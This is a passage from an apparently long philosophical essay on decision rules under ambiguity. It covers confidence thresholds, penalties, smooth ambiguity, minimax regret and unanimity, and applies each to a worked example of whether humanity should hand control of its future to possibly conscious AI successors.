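A higher threshold increases epistemic risk, which is the risk of ignoring a prior that turns out to be right. Hill points out that although ρ is a number, the rule depends only on how ρ orders the priors.

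Suppose the priors in the example's narrow set, from 0.5 to 0.8, have a reliability of 0.9. The other priors in the middle set, from 0.3 to 0.9, have a reliability of 0.5, and the rest of the wide set has 0.1. A reliability threshold of 0.3 removes every prior below *p* = 0.3, including *p* = 0.02. The handover is then worth 30, and the decision maker still keeps control. The threshold must be above 0.5 to leave only the narrow set, which makes the handover worth 50 and reverses the decision.

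An extreme prior can be among the most reliable, as in the third tennis match. Miss Julie has good reason to think that a given player's chance of winning is close to 0 or 1, and no reason to think it is near one half. The dispute over machine consciousness may have the same structure, if the systems either clearly can be conscious or clearly cannot. A reliability threshold could then retain *p* = 0.02 and exclude the best estimate of 0.7.

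Halpern and Leung (2018) later objected to sharp cut-offs of this kind in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. They complain that any plain set of priors draws a sharp line between the possible and the impossible. They also criticise a rule proposed by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, which discards priors whose likelihood, given the evidence, is too low compared with that of the best one. The cut-off in that rule is an extra and somewhat arbitrary parameter, and so is ρ₀. In the handover example, thresholds of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions, and it would be hard to justify choosing one over the other.

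Another problem with a fixed threshold is that it leaves the decision maker with a fixed set of priors, so certainty-independence still holds, and they must either accept both the 1 per cent trial and the full handover or refuse both. They could raise the threshold for small decisions and lower it for large ones, but they would then be using something like Hill's rule.

### Dividing by a confidence weight

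Discounting promises to avoid the cut-off. Chateauneuf and Faro (2011), in *On the Confidence Preferences Model*, develop a rule that they had published two years earlier. The decision maker gives each prior a confidence weight *w*(*P*) between 0 and 1, and at least one prior has the full weight of 1. Utility is measured from the worst possible consequence, which is set at 0. There is also a threshold *t* above 0, below which the decision maker discards a prior altogether:

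V(*f*) = min over all *P* with *w*(*P*) ≥ *t* of E_P[u(*f*)] / *w*(*P*)

Dividing by a small weight gives a large result, so a prior held with little confidence is less likely to supply the minimum. Keeping control has an expected utility of 40 under every prior, so its value is 40, set by the prior with full weight. For the handover, the extreme prior, *p* = 0.02, gives 2/*w*, where *w* is its weight. This is 4 if the weight is 0.5, 20 if it is 0.1, and 40 if it is 0.05. At a weight of 0.05 or less, the extreme prior no longer makes the handover worth less than keeping control.

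Less pessimistic priors can still rule out the handover. It is chosen only if 100*p*/*w* exceeds 40 for every prior above the threshold, so each value of *p* needs a weight below 2.5*p*. This limit is 0.25 for *p* = 0.1 and 0.75 for *p* = 0.3. If the decision maker gives *p* = 0.02 almost no weight but gives *p* = 0.3 a weight of 0.9, the handover is worth at most 33.

Discounting has no effect on the opinion of someone who is certain that the successors would be worthless. With *p* = 0 the expected utility of the handover is 0, and 0 divided by any positive weight is still 0. One adviser with this opinion could therefore block the handover even at a weight of one in a billion, unless the threshold removed the opinion entirely. The rule can discount the opinion of someone who is almost certain, but it has to exclude the opinion of someone who is completely certain, so it still has the sharp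 boundary that discounting was meant to avoid.

Chateauneuf and Faro also describe a version of their formula with no explicit threshold. More than one set of weights can fit the same preferences, and they single out the largest:

*w*\*(*P*) = the greatest lower bound, over all options *f*, of E_P[u(*f*)] / V(*f*)

If someone values the handover at 50, their weight for *p* = 0.02 can be at most 2/50, or 0.04, and their weight for *p* = 0 must be 0. The threshold remains because, as the two authors note, it is already implicit in these weights. Giving the handover any positive value excludes the view that worthwhile successors are impossible.

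These weights are also harder to interpret than the word "confidence" suggests. If a person maximises expected utility with *p* = 0.7, then by a result of Chateauneuf and Faro, their largest weight for any lower *p* is *p*/0.7, which is one half for *p* = 0.35 and about 0.03 for *p* = 0.02. But 100*p* divided by *p*/0.7 is 70 whatever *p* is, so none of these lower priors affects the decision, even the one with a weight of one half.

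More cautious people have higher weights. One way to represent them is to take the square root of the weights just given, which raises the weight of *p* = 0.02 to about 0.17. The value of the handover is then exactly 70*t*, where *t* is the threshold. This is about 12 at a threshold of 0.17, and exceeds 40 only if the threshold is above roughly 0.57. In this case the decision depends entirely on the threshold, even though the weights are gradual.

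### Adding a penalty

Another way to discount a prior is to add something to the expected utility it gives. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini axiomatised this approach in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences* (2006). Each prior has a penalty *c*(*P*) of at least 0, and at least one prior has a penalty of exactly 0:

V(*f*) = min over all *P* of (E_P[u(*f*)] + *c*(*P*))

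The name "penalty" makes sense if one imagines an opponent who picks the prior to make the option look bad and is penalized for picking an implausible one. If every prior in a set has a penalty of 0 and every other prior has an infinite penalty, the rule is maxmin over that set.

In the handover example, *p* = 0.02 contributes 2 + *c*, so a penalty of 38 is enough to stop it from blocking the handover. For *p* = 0, which is certainty that the successors would be worthless, the penalty needed is 40. A finite penalty can therefore neutralise *p* = 0, but no positive confidence weight can.

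The decision maker still has to decide how penalties vary across priors. A common choice comes from work by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent on decisions that remain sound when a model is somewhat wrong. They start from a reference prior and make the penalty proportional to relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability function departs from another. With two states, a reference value *q* and an alternative *p*, it is

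R(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

and the penalty is λR, where a smaller λ means more fear that the reference prior is wrong. If *q* is the best estimate of 0.7, R is about 1.09 for *p* = 0.02. Setting λ at 36 gives that prior a penalty of about 39, which is more than the 38 required. Yet the handover is worth only 38.5, because a less extreme prior now supplies the minimum. At *p* = 0.13 the expected utility is about 13 and the penalty only about 26. The handover becomes better than human control once λ exceeds about 38.

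Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, replace the single reference prior with a set *Q* of models they call structured, which have a substantive motivation, such as the rival climate models that a policy maker consults. Any other probability function is unstructured, and its penalty depends on its distance from the nearest member of *Q*. They describe the unstructured models as a protective belt against the possibility that every structured model is wrong. As λ grows without limit, the decision maker's concern about that possibility disappears and the rule becomes maxmin over *Q*.

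Suppose that *Q* is the narrow set from 0.5 to 0.8. The handover is then the better choice under every structured model, and maxmin over *Q* values it at 50. With a relative-entropy penalty and λ at 200, the handover is worth about 44 and is still the better choice. With λ at 100 it is worth 38, and the decision maker keeps control because of priors near *p* = 0.27 that no structured model supports. The extreme prior, *p* = 0.02, does not affect this result because its penalty is about 60. But if the decision maker counts it as a structured model, its penalty is 0 and the handover is worth at most 2. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the case against machine consciousness is a theory with reasons behind it, as a fringe view can easily be, or merely a possibility that nobody has excluded.

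Hill objects that the penalties and the confidence weights mix belief with taste, just as a maxmin chooser's credal set does. Hill also knew of no argument that rationality favours these rules in particular. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have since partly supplied one by deriving their penalty from axioms intended as norms for choosing with models one knows to be simplified. Their rule also separates the set of models from the fear that the models are wrong. But it answers Hill's second objection better than the first, because a person's doubts about a whole set of models could reflect either the evidence or their temperament.

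### Averaging over priors

Maxmin and the rules above all value an option by a minimum over priors. Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji use an average instead in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). The decision maker assigns a second-order probability μ(*P*) to each prior, which is the probability that *P* is the right one. They then apply a transformation φ to each expected utility before averaging:

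V(*f*) = sum over all *P* of μ(*P*) φ(E_P[u(*f*)])

If φ is a straight line, the result is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves downwards, bad expected utilities lower the average more than equally distant good ones raise it, so the decision maker is averse to uncertainty about the priors.

Suppose that μ is 0.01 for *p* = 0.02 and 0.99 for *p* = 0.7. The plain average of the two expected utilities is 69.3. Now let φ(*x*) = −exp(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more aversion. Converted back into the sure utility that the decision maker would consider equally good, the value of the handover is

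−(1/*a*) ln(0.01 e^(−2*a*) + 0.99 e^(−70*a*))

This value is about 65 when *a* is 0.05 and about 25 when *a* is 0.2. The decision maker switches from handing over to keeping control when *a* reaches about 0.12. As *a* grows further, the value approaches 2, its value under maxmin.

Unlike maxmin, this rule depends on how many advisers hold the extreme view and how good their reasons are, provided that μ reflects these. But the effect can be weak. When *a* is 0.2, reducing the probability of the extreme prior from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the value of the handover only from 25 to about 36.5. The probability has to fall to about 1 in 2,000 before the handover is worth as much as human control. A very averse person can therefore reject the handover because of a fringe view they consider almost certainly wrong.

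The model is attractive because μ seems to represent only belief and φ only taste. Hill asks why someone who can state such precise second-order probabilities does not combine them. In the example, 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.7 gives *p* = 0.693, which could then be used to calculate expected utility in the ordinary way. Someone who does not combine them may treat a 20 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance of a prize differently from a 10 per cent chance of the same prize, which critics have compared to being unable to multiply.

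Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, distinguishes uncertainty about the state of the world within a model from uncertainty about which model is right. The first is physical, like the randomness of a coin whose bias is known, while the second comes from ignorance, as when nobody has tested the coin. Someone may give heads a probability of one half in both cases and still prefer to bet on the tested coin. Marinacci argues that people may reasonably have different attitudes to the two sources of uncertainty because they have different degrees of confidence in their judgements about each. Hill considers this defence the most explicit reply to the objection.

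Hill replies with three situations that a policy maker might face:

1. Experts are very confident of a probability distribution, and all the uncertainty is physical.
2. They are equally confident of the same distribution, but all the uncertainty comes from ignorance.
3. The uncertainty again comes from ignorance and the experts have little confidence in any distribution, but they produce the same one when pressed.

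The smooth model allows the policy maker to decide differently in the first two situations, where the experts are equally confident, and requires the same decision in the last two, where their confidence differs. If differences in confidence justify φ, then φ represents something the experts know and the policy maker does not, so the model no longer separates belief from taste. If φ represents taste alone, the defence no longer explains why the two sources should be treated differently.

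This criticism applies especially strongly to the handover example. The model treats the figure of 0.01 the same way whether it comes from long study of theories of consciousness or from an adviser who had no idea and had to write something down. Marinacci's distinction also fits the example poorly, because an opinion such as *p* = 0.02 does not describe a random mechanism as a coin's bias does. Chance may affect what aims the successors end up with, but whether a given kind of machine can be conscious is presumably not a matter of chance.

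Hill proves that no smooth model with aversion to uncertainty can fit all of the following choices. The governor with the urn relies on his advisers' estimate for the small bet and accepts that bet. For any version of the large bet that could lose him more than $10 million, he ignores their estimate and allows for 10,000 red balls. This result counts against the smooth model only if the governor's choices are reasonable, but it shows that the model and the confidence rule are different theories of caution.

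### When the decision grows or shrinks

The discounting rules make a prior's influence depend on the size of the decision, though in different ways. The table shows what it takes to stop *p* = 0.02 from blocking the 1 per cent trial (which yields 40.6 or 39.6), the full handover, and a handover ten times as large (which yields 1,000 or 0 and competes with a sure 400). The largest handover is a bigger decision measured in the same units; a mere change of units would multiply the penalties by ten as well. The last row keeps the second-order probabilities at 0.01 and 0.99.

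| Rule | 1 per cent trial | Full handover | Tenfold handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability threshold | Reliability below ρ₀ | Reliability below ρ₀ | Reliability below ρ₀ |
| Confidence weight | At most 0.99 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.05 |
| Penalty | At least 0.38 | At least 38 | At least 380 |
| Smooth model | *a* at most about 12 | *a* at most about 0.12 | *a* at most about 0.012 |

A fixed penalty has less effect as the stakes grow. With a relative-entropy penalty and λ at 40, the original handover is worth about 41 and just beats human control. The tenfold handover is worth only about 48, against 400 for human control, and no increase in the value of worthwhile successors could raise it noticeably further. A fixed penalty therefore doesn't permanently remove the fringe view's influence, but it does provide the extra caution that Hill's maxim calls for when more is at stake.

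Unlike maxmin, the discounting rules can accept the trial and refuse the full handover. A penalty of 10 on *p* = 0.02 has this effect, as long as the milder pessimistic priors also carry small penalties. So a person does not need nested sets to treat small and large decisions differently.

The penalty does not depend on how bad the outcome would be if the option went wrong. For example, suppose a gamble that pays 1 or 0 is offered as an alternative to a sure 0.4. The decision maker stands to gain 0.6 or lose 0.4, as in the trial, so the required penalty is 0.38 in both cases. The smooth model with this particular φ also treats them alike. But someone who loses the trial still has 39.6, while someone who loses the gamble has nothing. Hill's rule distinguishes the two by using the narrow set for the trial and the wide set for the gamble. Confidence weights also distinguish them, since the weight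 on *p* = 0.02 must be at most 0.99 for the trial and at most 0.05 for the gamble.

Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that such differences follow from the axioms. With penalties, adding the same amount to every outcome leaves aversion to ambiguity unchanged, and scaling the outcomes up increases it. With confidence weights, adding the same amount tends to reduce aversion, and scaling leaves it unchanged. They compare these predictions with the experiments by Baillon and Placido. When the same amount was added to every outcome, about 40 per cent of the subjects remained equally averse to ambiguity and another 40 per cent became less averse. When the outcomes were scaled up, almost half became less averse, the opposite of what penalties imply. Neither model describes everyone, and the results do not establish how cautious to be about a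 decision with far higher stakes than any experiment.

The discounting rules also require more precise judgements from the advisers than a confidence ranking does because, as Hill emphasises, the size of the numbers matters as well as their order. An adviser who gives *p* = 0.02 a confidence weight of 0.04 allows the handover, but a weight of 0.06 would block it, and few people could say which figure better expresses their doubts about machine consciousness.

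### When the optimistic extreme decides

All the rules so far are pessimistic, so the threat to the handover comes from low values of *p*. Some other rules give the most optimistic prior as much influence as the most pessimistic one, or more. The α-maxmin rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utilities:

V(*f*) = α × (lowest E_P[u(*f*)]) + (1 − α) × (highest E_P[u(*f*)])

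When α is 1, the α-maxmin rule is the same as maxmin. Over the wide set from 0.02 to 0.98, the handover is worth 2α + 98(1 − α), which exceeds 40 when α is below about 0.6. A decision maker who gives the two extremes equal weight values the handover at 50 and hands over. If they then rule out values of *p* above 0.7, the handover is worth 36 and they keep control. Under maxmin, lowering the upper bound would have no effect. The α-maxmin rule therefore weakens the effect of one fringe view by also counting the opposite one, but the best estimate still has no effect. The rule also satisfies certainty-independence, so it cannot separate the trial from the full handover.

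Under minimax expected regret, the optimistic extreme has influence for another reason. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields there than the best available option. Keeping control has a regret of 60 if the successors are worthwhile, and handing over has a regret of 40 if they are not. In each case, the other option has no regret. The decision maker calculates each option's expected regret under every prior and chooses the option whose highest expected regret is lowest.

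For the handover, expected regret is 40(1 − *p*), which over the wide set is highest at the pessimistic extreme, *p* = 0.02, where it is 39.2. For human control it is 60*p*, which is highest at the optimistic extreme, *p* = 0.98, where it is 58.8. The decision maker therefore hands over control, whereas a maxmin chooser with the same set refuses. Human control has the higher maximum regret because the possible gain from a handover (60) is larger than the possible loss (40). If the upper bound were 0.65, the highest regret of keeping control would be 39, and the decision maker would keep it.

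With a single prior, minimising expected regret and maximising expected utility always lead to the same choice. They can differ only with several priors, because the two options may then have their worst cases under different priors. It is debatable whether missing a better future is as bad as losing an adequate one. People who keep control may be able to hand it over later, once they know more, whereas a failed handover may be permanent. The example leaves out this value of waiting, so it probably overstates the regret of keeping control.

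Regret also depends on which options are available. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a baker's robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes and has broken either one or ten of them. The customer will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten.

| Option | Payoff if one is broken | Payoff if ten are broken | Highest regret | Highest regret with a fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
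| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |

With these three options, checking has the lowest maximum regret. The fourth option doubles the gains and losses of continuing. The robot should not choose it, because its maximum regret is 20,000. But once it is available, the robot should continue instead of checking.

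The same effect can occur in the handover decision. Suppose that people could also choose a programme that would yield 80 if the successors would have been worthless and 0 otherwise. The highest expected regret of handing over rises to 78.4, while that of keeping control rises to 59.6, so keeping control is now the better choice. The programme has the highest figure of the three, at 98. Under maxmin, adding an unattractive option never changes the ranking of the others. A regret minimiser choosing between human and artificial successors would first have to decide which futures count as available, which is not much easier than deciding which priors to admit.

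Halpern and Leung add weights to this rule. Each prior has a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one at 1, and the decision maker multiplies the expected regret under each prior by its weight before looking for the highest. If all the weights are 1, the rule is ordinary minimax expected regret, and if there is only one prior, it agrees with expected utility. Chateauneuf and Faro divide a utility by the weight, but here the weight multiplies a regret, so *p* = 0 causes no special difficulty. Under that prior, the weighted regret of handing over is 40 times the weight, which approaches zero as the weight does.

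In the handover example, giving the best estimate of 0.7 full weight settles the matter. Keeping control then has a weighted regret of at least 42, and the regret of handing over cannot exceed 40 under any prior, so no pessimistic prior can block the handover, whatever its weight. This result depends on the payoffs. If human control were worth 45, reducing the weight of optimistic priors could let a pessimistic one block the handover. Without weights, the handover would still win, because keeping control would have a regret of 53.9 at *p* = 0.98, while handing over would have a regret of 44.1 at *p* = 0.02. But if every value of *p* above 0.7 had a weight of one half, the largest weighted regret of keeping control would fall to 38.5, its regret at the best estimate. The prior *p* = 0.02 would then block the handover if its own weight were above about 0.87.

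The weights need not decline steadily on either side of a best estimate. Chateauneuf and Faro require that a prior lying between two others has at least the smaller of their two weights. Halpern and Leung drop this requirement because someone may know that one of two hypotheses is correct and that nothing in between is, as with Miss Julie's third match. They also propose revising the weights by comparing how well each prior predicted what happened. If the robot learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the probability of this was 0.9 under the hypothesis of one broken cupcake and about 0.35 under the hypothesis of ten. The weight of the second hypothesis becomes 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. The method is suitable only when the process that generates the observations stays the same.

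## Does the extreme prior return when the stakes are highest?

Hill's confidence rule gives an extreme prior no influence on small decisions and full influence on the largest ones, whereas the discounting rules leave it some influence on most decisions. A complete and irreversible handover to AI successors would be among the largest decisions possible, so Hill's rule offers the least protection against a fringe view there.

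### Why the rule becomes maxmin

At some level of stakes, the cautiousness coefficient *D* must select the widest set in the ranking, *W*. For options with stakes that high, the confidence rule is maxmin with *W* as the credal set. The full handover has stakes that high, so human control beats it by 40 to 2 under both rules.

At lower stakes the confidence rule is less cautious. If *N* is the smallest set in the ranking, then because the sets are nested,

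min over *W* of E_P[u(*f*)] ≤ V(*f*) ≤ min over *N* of E_P[u(*f*)]

For the handover, these limits are 2 and 50. As the stakes rise, the rule moves from the upper limit to the lower one.

Irreversibility moves the handover towards the lower limit. Discussing climate policy and the precautionary principle, Hill remarks that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. If people could take control back from worthless successors and still have a future worth 35, the worst outcome would be 35. *D* would then assign the narrow set, and the handover would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 35, or 67.5. Maxmin over the wide set would value this reversible handover at only 36.3 and reject it. If the handover were irreversible, both rules would value it at 2. But people could reverse a handover only if they noticed that the successors were worthless, and they might not notice if unconscious machines behaved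 as though they were conscious.

A prior outside *W* has no influence, however high the stakes are. The example's wide set starts at 0.02, so it already excludes the view that worthwhile successors are impossible. Excluding 0.02 as well would change little, because the handover is worth only 30 even under the middle set, which starts at 0.3. To approve the handover, the decision maker would need a reason to use the narrow set for an enormous decision.

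### Reserving the widest set for something worse

A future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one, in which the successors feel nothing. The decision maker could give a future of suffering a utility below 0, reserve the wide set for options that might lead to it, and use the middle set for options whose worst outcome is an empty future. The prior *p* = 0.02 would then have no influence on the handover. But the handover would still be worth only 30 under the prior *p* = 0.3, which is not a fringe view, so the decision maker would keep control.

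The decision maker would choose the handover if *D* assigned the narrow set to every option with no outcome below 0. Hill's model permits this, since it requires only that the sets never shrink as the stakes rise. Yet the decision maker would be risking the whole human future on one of the judgements in the ranking that they hold with least confidence. This breaks none of the axioms, but it is hard to reconcile with the maxim that motivates the model.

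The proposal also assumes that the handover could not itself lead to suffering. Successors might suffer if they were conscious, and consciousness is part of what would make them worthwhile. Hill's measure takes the worst consequence over all non-null states, which are those that make a difference to at least one of the person's preferences. A state therefore counts if any prior in the ranking gives it a positive probability, however small.

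This gives an extreme prior a second way to affect the decision. Suppose a future of suffering has a utility of −100, and only one admitted prior gives it any chance of following a handover, at 1 in 1,000. By itself, that chance lowers the handover's expected utility by about 0.1. But it also lowers the worst outcome from 0 to −100, so *D* assigns the wide set instead of the middle one, and the handover's value falls from 30 to about 2. Almost all of that fall comes from the other pessimistic priors, which the wide set brings back.

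### Other measures of the stakes

Hill's framework allows measures of stakes other than the worst consequence. The table applies the worst-consequence measure and several others to the handover example, with a threshold of 30 where a measure needs one.

| Measure of stakes | Full handover | Keeping control | Probabilities it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0 | 40 | Only which outcomes are possible |
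| Spread between best and worst outcomes | 100 | 0 | Only which outcomes are possible |
| Worst outcome on the menu | 0 | 0 | Only which outcomes are possible |
| Largest difference between the two options in any state | 60 | 60 | Only which states are possible |
| Chance of falling below 30, by the best estimate | 0.3 | 0 | The best estimate |
| Highest chance of falling below 30, over the wide set | 0.98 | 0 | The wide set |

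Adding the same amount to every outcome improves the worst one but leaves the spread unchanged. But without that addition, the two measures agree in the example. The handover has a far larger spread than any smaller transfer of control, so a decision maker who measured stakes by the spread would still assign it the widest set. Measuring stakes by the largest difference between the options has the same effect. That difference occurs in the state where the successors are worthwhile, so a large possible gain raises the stakes as much as an equal possible loss. Hill also mentions the best consequence as a measure, but wonders whether anyone who used it would want to combine it with a rule as pessimistic as maxmin.

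Measuring the stakes by the worst outcome on the menu would make matters worse. Every option would then be evaluated with the set of probabilities that the most dangerous option requires. The confidence rule accepts the 1 per cent trial when the only alternative is keeping control. Under this measure, it would reject the trial if the full handover were also available, because *D* would assign the wide set to the trial too. Minimax regret depends on the menu in a similar way.

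The chance of falling below a threshold looks like a more helpful measure of the stakes, because a very unlikely disaster would add little to it. For the handover this chance is 1 − *p*, so the decision maker needs a value of *p* before they can choose the set from which to take *p*. Hill suggests calculating the chance from either the smallest or the largest set in the ranking. Taking the highest chance over the largest set gives 0.98, so the extreme prior *p* = 0.02 determines the stakes as well as the value. Taking the lowest chance gives 0.02, which comes from the most optimistic prior.

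The best estimate gives a chance of 0.3, which might count as moderate stakes under *D*. But the decision maker is then using the best estimate to decide how far to rely on it. Suppose an enthusiast's best estimate is *p* = 0.99. By this measure the handover has only a 1 per cent chance of falling below 30, so the stakes are low and *D* assigns a small set around 0.99. The rule would therefore require less confidence from people who are more overconfident, and the enthusiast would never use the wider sets, even if very little evidence supported the estimate.

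A threshold also treats an empty future and a future of suffering alike, since both fall below it. One of the measures in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* accounts for how bad such outcomes are by using the expected utility of the part of an option that falls below the threshold, but Hill has to assume a probability measure to calculate it. So the measures that could lower the stakes of the handover rely on an assumed answer to part of the question in dispute.

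### When keeping control is risky too

So far human control has yielded a sure 40. Suppose instead that it yields 50 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not. If the best estimate of the chance of survival is 0.8, human control still has an expected utility of 40. But its worst outcome is now 0, the same as the handover's, so the confidence rule assigns the wide set to both options.

The next table adds illustrative bounds on the chance of survival to the example's ranking, with two versions of the wide set.

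| Set | Lowest *p* | Value of handing over | Lowest chance of survival | Value of keeping control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 50 | 0.7 | 35 | Hand over |
| Middle | 0.3 | 30 | 0.5 | 25 | Hand over |
| Wide, with a higher bound on survival | 0.02 | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | Keep control |
| Wide, with a lower bound on survival | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | Hand over |

Handing over is the better choice on the narrow and middle sets, as it is at the best estimate. On the wide set, the choice depends on which of two extreme priors is more extreme. If *s* is the lowest admitted chance of survival, keeping control is worth 50*s*, which equals 2 when *s* is 0.04. A decision maker who admits a survival chance as low as 3 per cent hands over, while one who admits nothing below 5 per cent keeps control. It is hard to see what evidence could justify choosing one of those bounds over the other.

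The comparison is also odd because the two minimum values can come from different priors. Suppose the set contains the views of two advisers and every average of them. The first puts *p* at 0.02 and humanity's chance of survival at 0.9, so the handover is worth 2 and human control 45. The second puts *p* at 0.6 and the chance of survival at 0.01, so the handover is worth 60 and human control 0.5. Each adviser sees a large difference between the options, but they favor opposite ones. Maxmin compares the first adviser's value for the handover, 2, with the second's value for human control, 0.5, and recommends the handover by a margin of 1.5, for a reason neither adviser would give.

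A cautious rule gives a clear recommendation when one option is safe. But when both options could leave nothing of value, caution about machines favors one and caution about people favors the other, and the confidence ranking does not determine which should prevail.

### Requiring every prior to agree

The decision maker could avoid mixing the advisers' views by comparing the options under one prior at a time, and preferring an option only if it does better under every prior. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of this kind in *Knightian Decision Theory*, first circulated in 1986. It drops the completeness axiom, which requires people either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Bewley instead assumes inertia, meaning that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000),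 a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, presents inertia as a form of caution, since someone unsure whether a change would leave them better off has little reason to make it.

Hill combines this unanimity rule with a confidence ranking. *D* now assigns a set to each pair of options according to the stakes of the choice between them, and the decision maker considers *g* at least as good as *f* exactly when

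E_P[u(*g*)] ≥ E_P[u(*f*)] for all *P* in *D*(*f*, *g*)

If neither option does at least as well as the other under every prior in the set, the decision maker has no preference between them. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two options would usually come to prefer one if it were slightly improved.

Hill illustrates the rule with an urn of black and white balls. A person has drawn 15 times, replacing the ball each time, and nine draws were black. A small bet wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white. A large bet wins $1.5 million on black and loses $1 million on white. Each is favourable if the chance of black exceeds 0.4, which is also the threshold in the handover example. If the chance were exactly 0.4, nine or more of the 15 draws would be black only about 9.5 per cent of the time. A standard statistical test therefore rejects 0.4 at the 10 per cent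 level but not at the stricter 5 per cent level. On this evidence, someone could reasonably accept the small bet and have no settled preference about the large one.

In this version of the model, higher stakes can make a preference disappear but cannot reverse it. If *g* does better than *f* under every prior in a small set, *f* cannot do better under every prior in a larger set that contains the small one. The maxmin version allows reversals, so the two versions treat the handover differently. The next table returns to the example in which human control yields a guaranteed 40.

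| Admitted values of *p* | Maxmin | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Hand over | Hand over |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Keep control | No preference |
| 0.02 to 0.98 | Keep control | No preference |
| 0.02 to 0.35 | Keep control | Keep control |

An extreme pessimist can stop the decision maker from preferring the handover, but cannot make them prefer human control, because that would require *p* to be 0.4 or less under every admitted prior. An extreme optimist can likewise prevent a preference for human control, but cannot create one for the handover. If everyone else put *p* between 0.02 and 0.35, admitting a single prior of 0.98 would remove the preference for human control.

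The idea that a rational person may leave options unranked also has roots in philosophy. *On indeterminate probabilities* (Levi, 1974) was an early challenge to the demand for a single prior. Levi's test for choosing differs from unanimity. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) counts an option as admissible only if it is best under at least one prior that the person permits. In the handover example, the prior *p* = 0.02 makes human control admissible but does not exclude the handover, which is best at *p* = 0.7.

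Levi argues that unanimity and maxmin can both go wrong when there are three options. Suppose a person can take a gamble that wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, take a second gamble that wins $55 if it is false and loses $45 if it is true, or decline both. The person permits every probability from 0 to 1 for the hypothesis. The first gamble has a positive expected value if that probability is above 0.45, and the second has one if it is below 0.55, so at least one gamble is always better than declining. Unanimity still allows the person to decline, because neither gamble is better than declining under every prior, and maxmin requires the person to decline.

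The same thing could happen with AI successors. Suppose that exactly one of two theories of consciousness is true, and that people could build either of two kinds of successor, each worthwhile only if its corresponding theory is true. Under any prior, one of the two handovers has an expected utility of at least 50, so keeping control, at 40, is never the best option and is inadmissible by Levi's test. But if each theory's probability can be as low as 0.02, each handover's lowest expected utility is 2, and maxmin requires people to keep control. The conflict would disappear if people could divide the future equally between the two kinds, since that would yield a sure 50, but Levi considers it exceptional for every such mixture to be available.

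### Forced choices and deferral

Someone with no preference between the handover and human control may still have to choose. Hill distinguishes two strategies for doing so. A person who respects confidence uses only the judgements they hold firmly enough for the stakes, and then needs a further rule, such as maxmin over the set of probabilities consistent with those judgements. A person who goes on hunches uses all their beliefs, however weakly held, and so uses the smallest set in the ranking. Hill associates the first strategy with a governor deciding whether to permit a nuclear plant, and the second with an entrepreneur or a general in the heat of battle.

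In the handover example, respecting confidence makes the handover worth 2, and the decision maker keeps control. Going on hunches means using the best estimate, which makes the handover worth 70. So when the decision maker has to choose, the extreme prior has either as much influence as it has under maxmin or none.

Respecting confidence can also lead to circular choices if the stakes depend on which pair of options is being compared. Hill's example has a sure 500, a bet that yields 4,100 or −2,000, and a safer bet that yields 1,000 or 0. Both bets win in the same state, which has a probability of 0.6 by the best estimate. When one of the options could lose 2,000, the decision maker allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.8. At the lowest of these, the riskier bet is worth 440, so it loses to the sure 500 but beats the safer bet, which is worth 400. When the choice is between the safer bet and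 the sure 500, neither option can lose anything, so the decision maker uses the best estimate alone. The safer bet is then worth 600 and beats the sure 500.

Hill proves that a person who wants to avoid such circles has to judge each option by its own stakes. If they also take a sure outcome whenever they do not clearly prefer the uncertain option, they follow a form of the maxmin rule in which the set of probabilities depends on the option's stakes. When an option's stakes are measured by its worst consequence, this is the rule from *Confidence and decision*, under which the handover loses by 40 to 2. Requiring unanimity therefore limits the extreme prior's influence only while the decision maker can avoid choosing.

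In *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, Hill (2015) considers people who can defer a choice by accepting a penalty. They choose if some option is best under every prior in the set that *D* assigns to the menu. If none is, they compare the penalty with the psychological burden of deciding without enough confidence, which rises with the level of confidence the decision requires. They defer if the burden is greater, and otherwise choose by the best estimate.

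Suppose that deciding on the full handover without enough confidence carries a psychological penalty of 15. If the penalty for waiting is 5, the decision maker defers. If a rival's progress raises the penalty for waiting to 20, they decide at once, use *p* = 0.7 and hand over control. They have gone from extreme caution to none, although their evidence about the successors has not changed. Anyone who could raise the penalty for waiting could therefore bring about a handover. Hill notes that when this penalty is too high, a decision maker could use maxmin over the assigned set instead of the best estimate, which would lead them to keep control. It is also doubtful whether a society should give any weight to the discomfort of deciding when its whole future is at stake.

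Hill's model doesn't specify what happens after a person defers. The decision may pass to someone else, to the person's later self, or to nature, in which case the status quo continues. In standard economic accounts, people defer mainly because someone else, or their later self, will know more. Hill's model allows them to defer merely because they are unsure, like an investor who pays a fund manager more than the manager's extra information is worth. But if waiting brings no new evidence about AI successors, whoever takes over the decision will have the same wide set of probabilities and the same reason to defer.

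### Who benefits from the default

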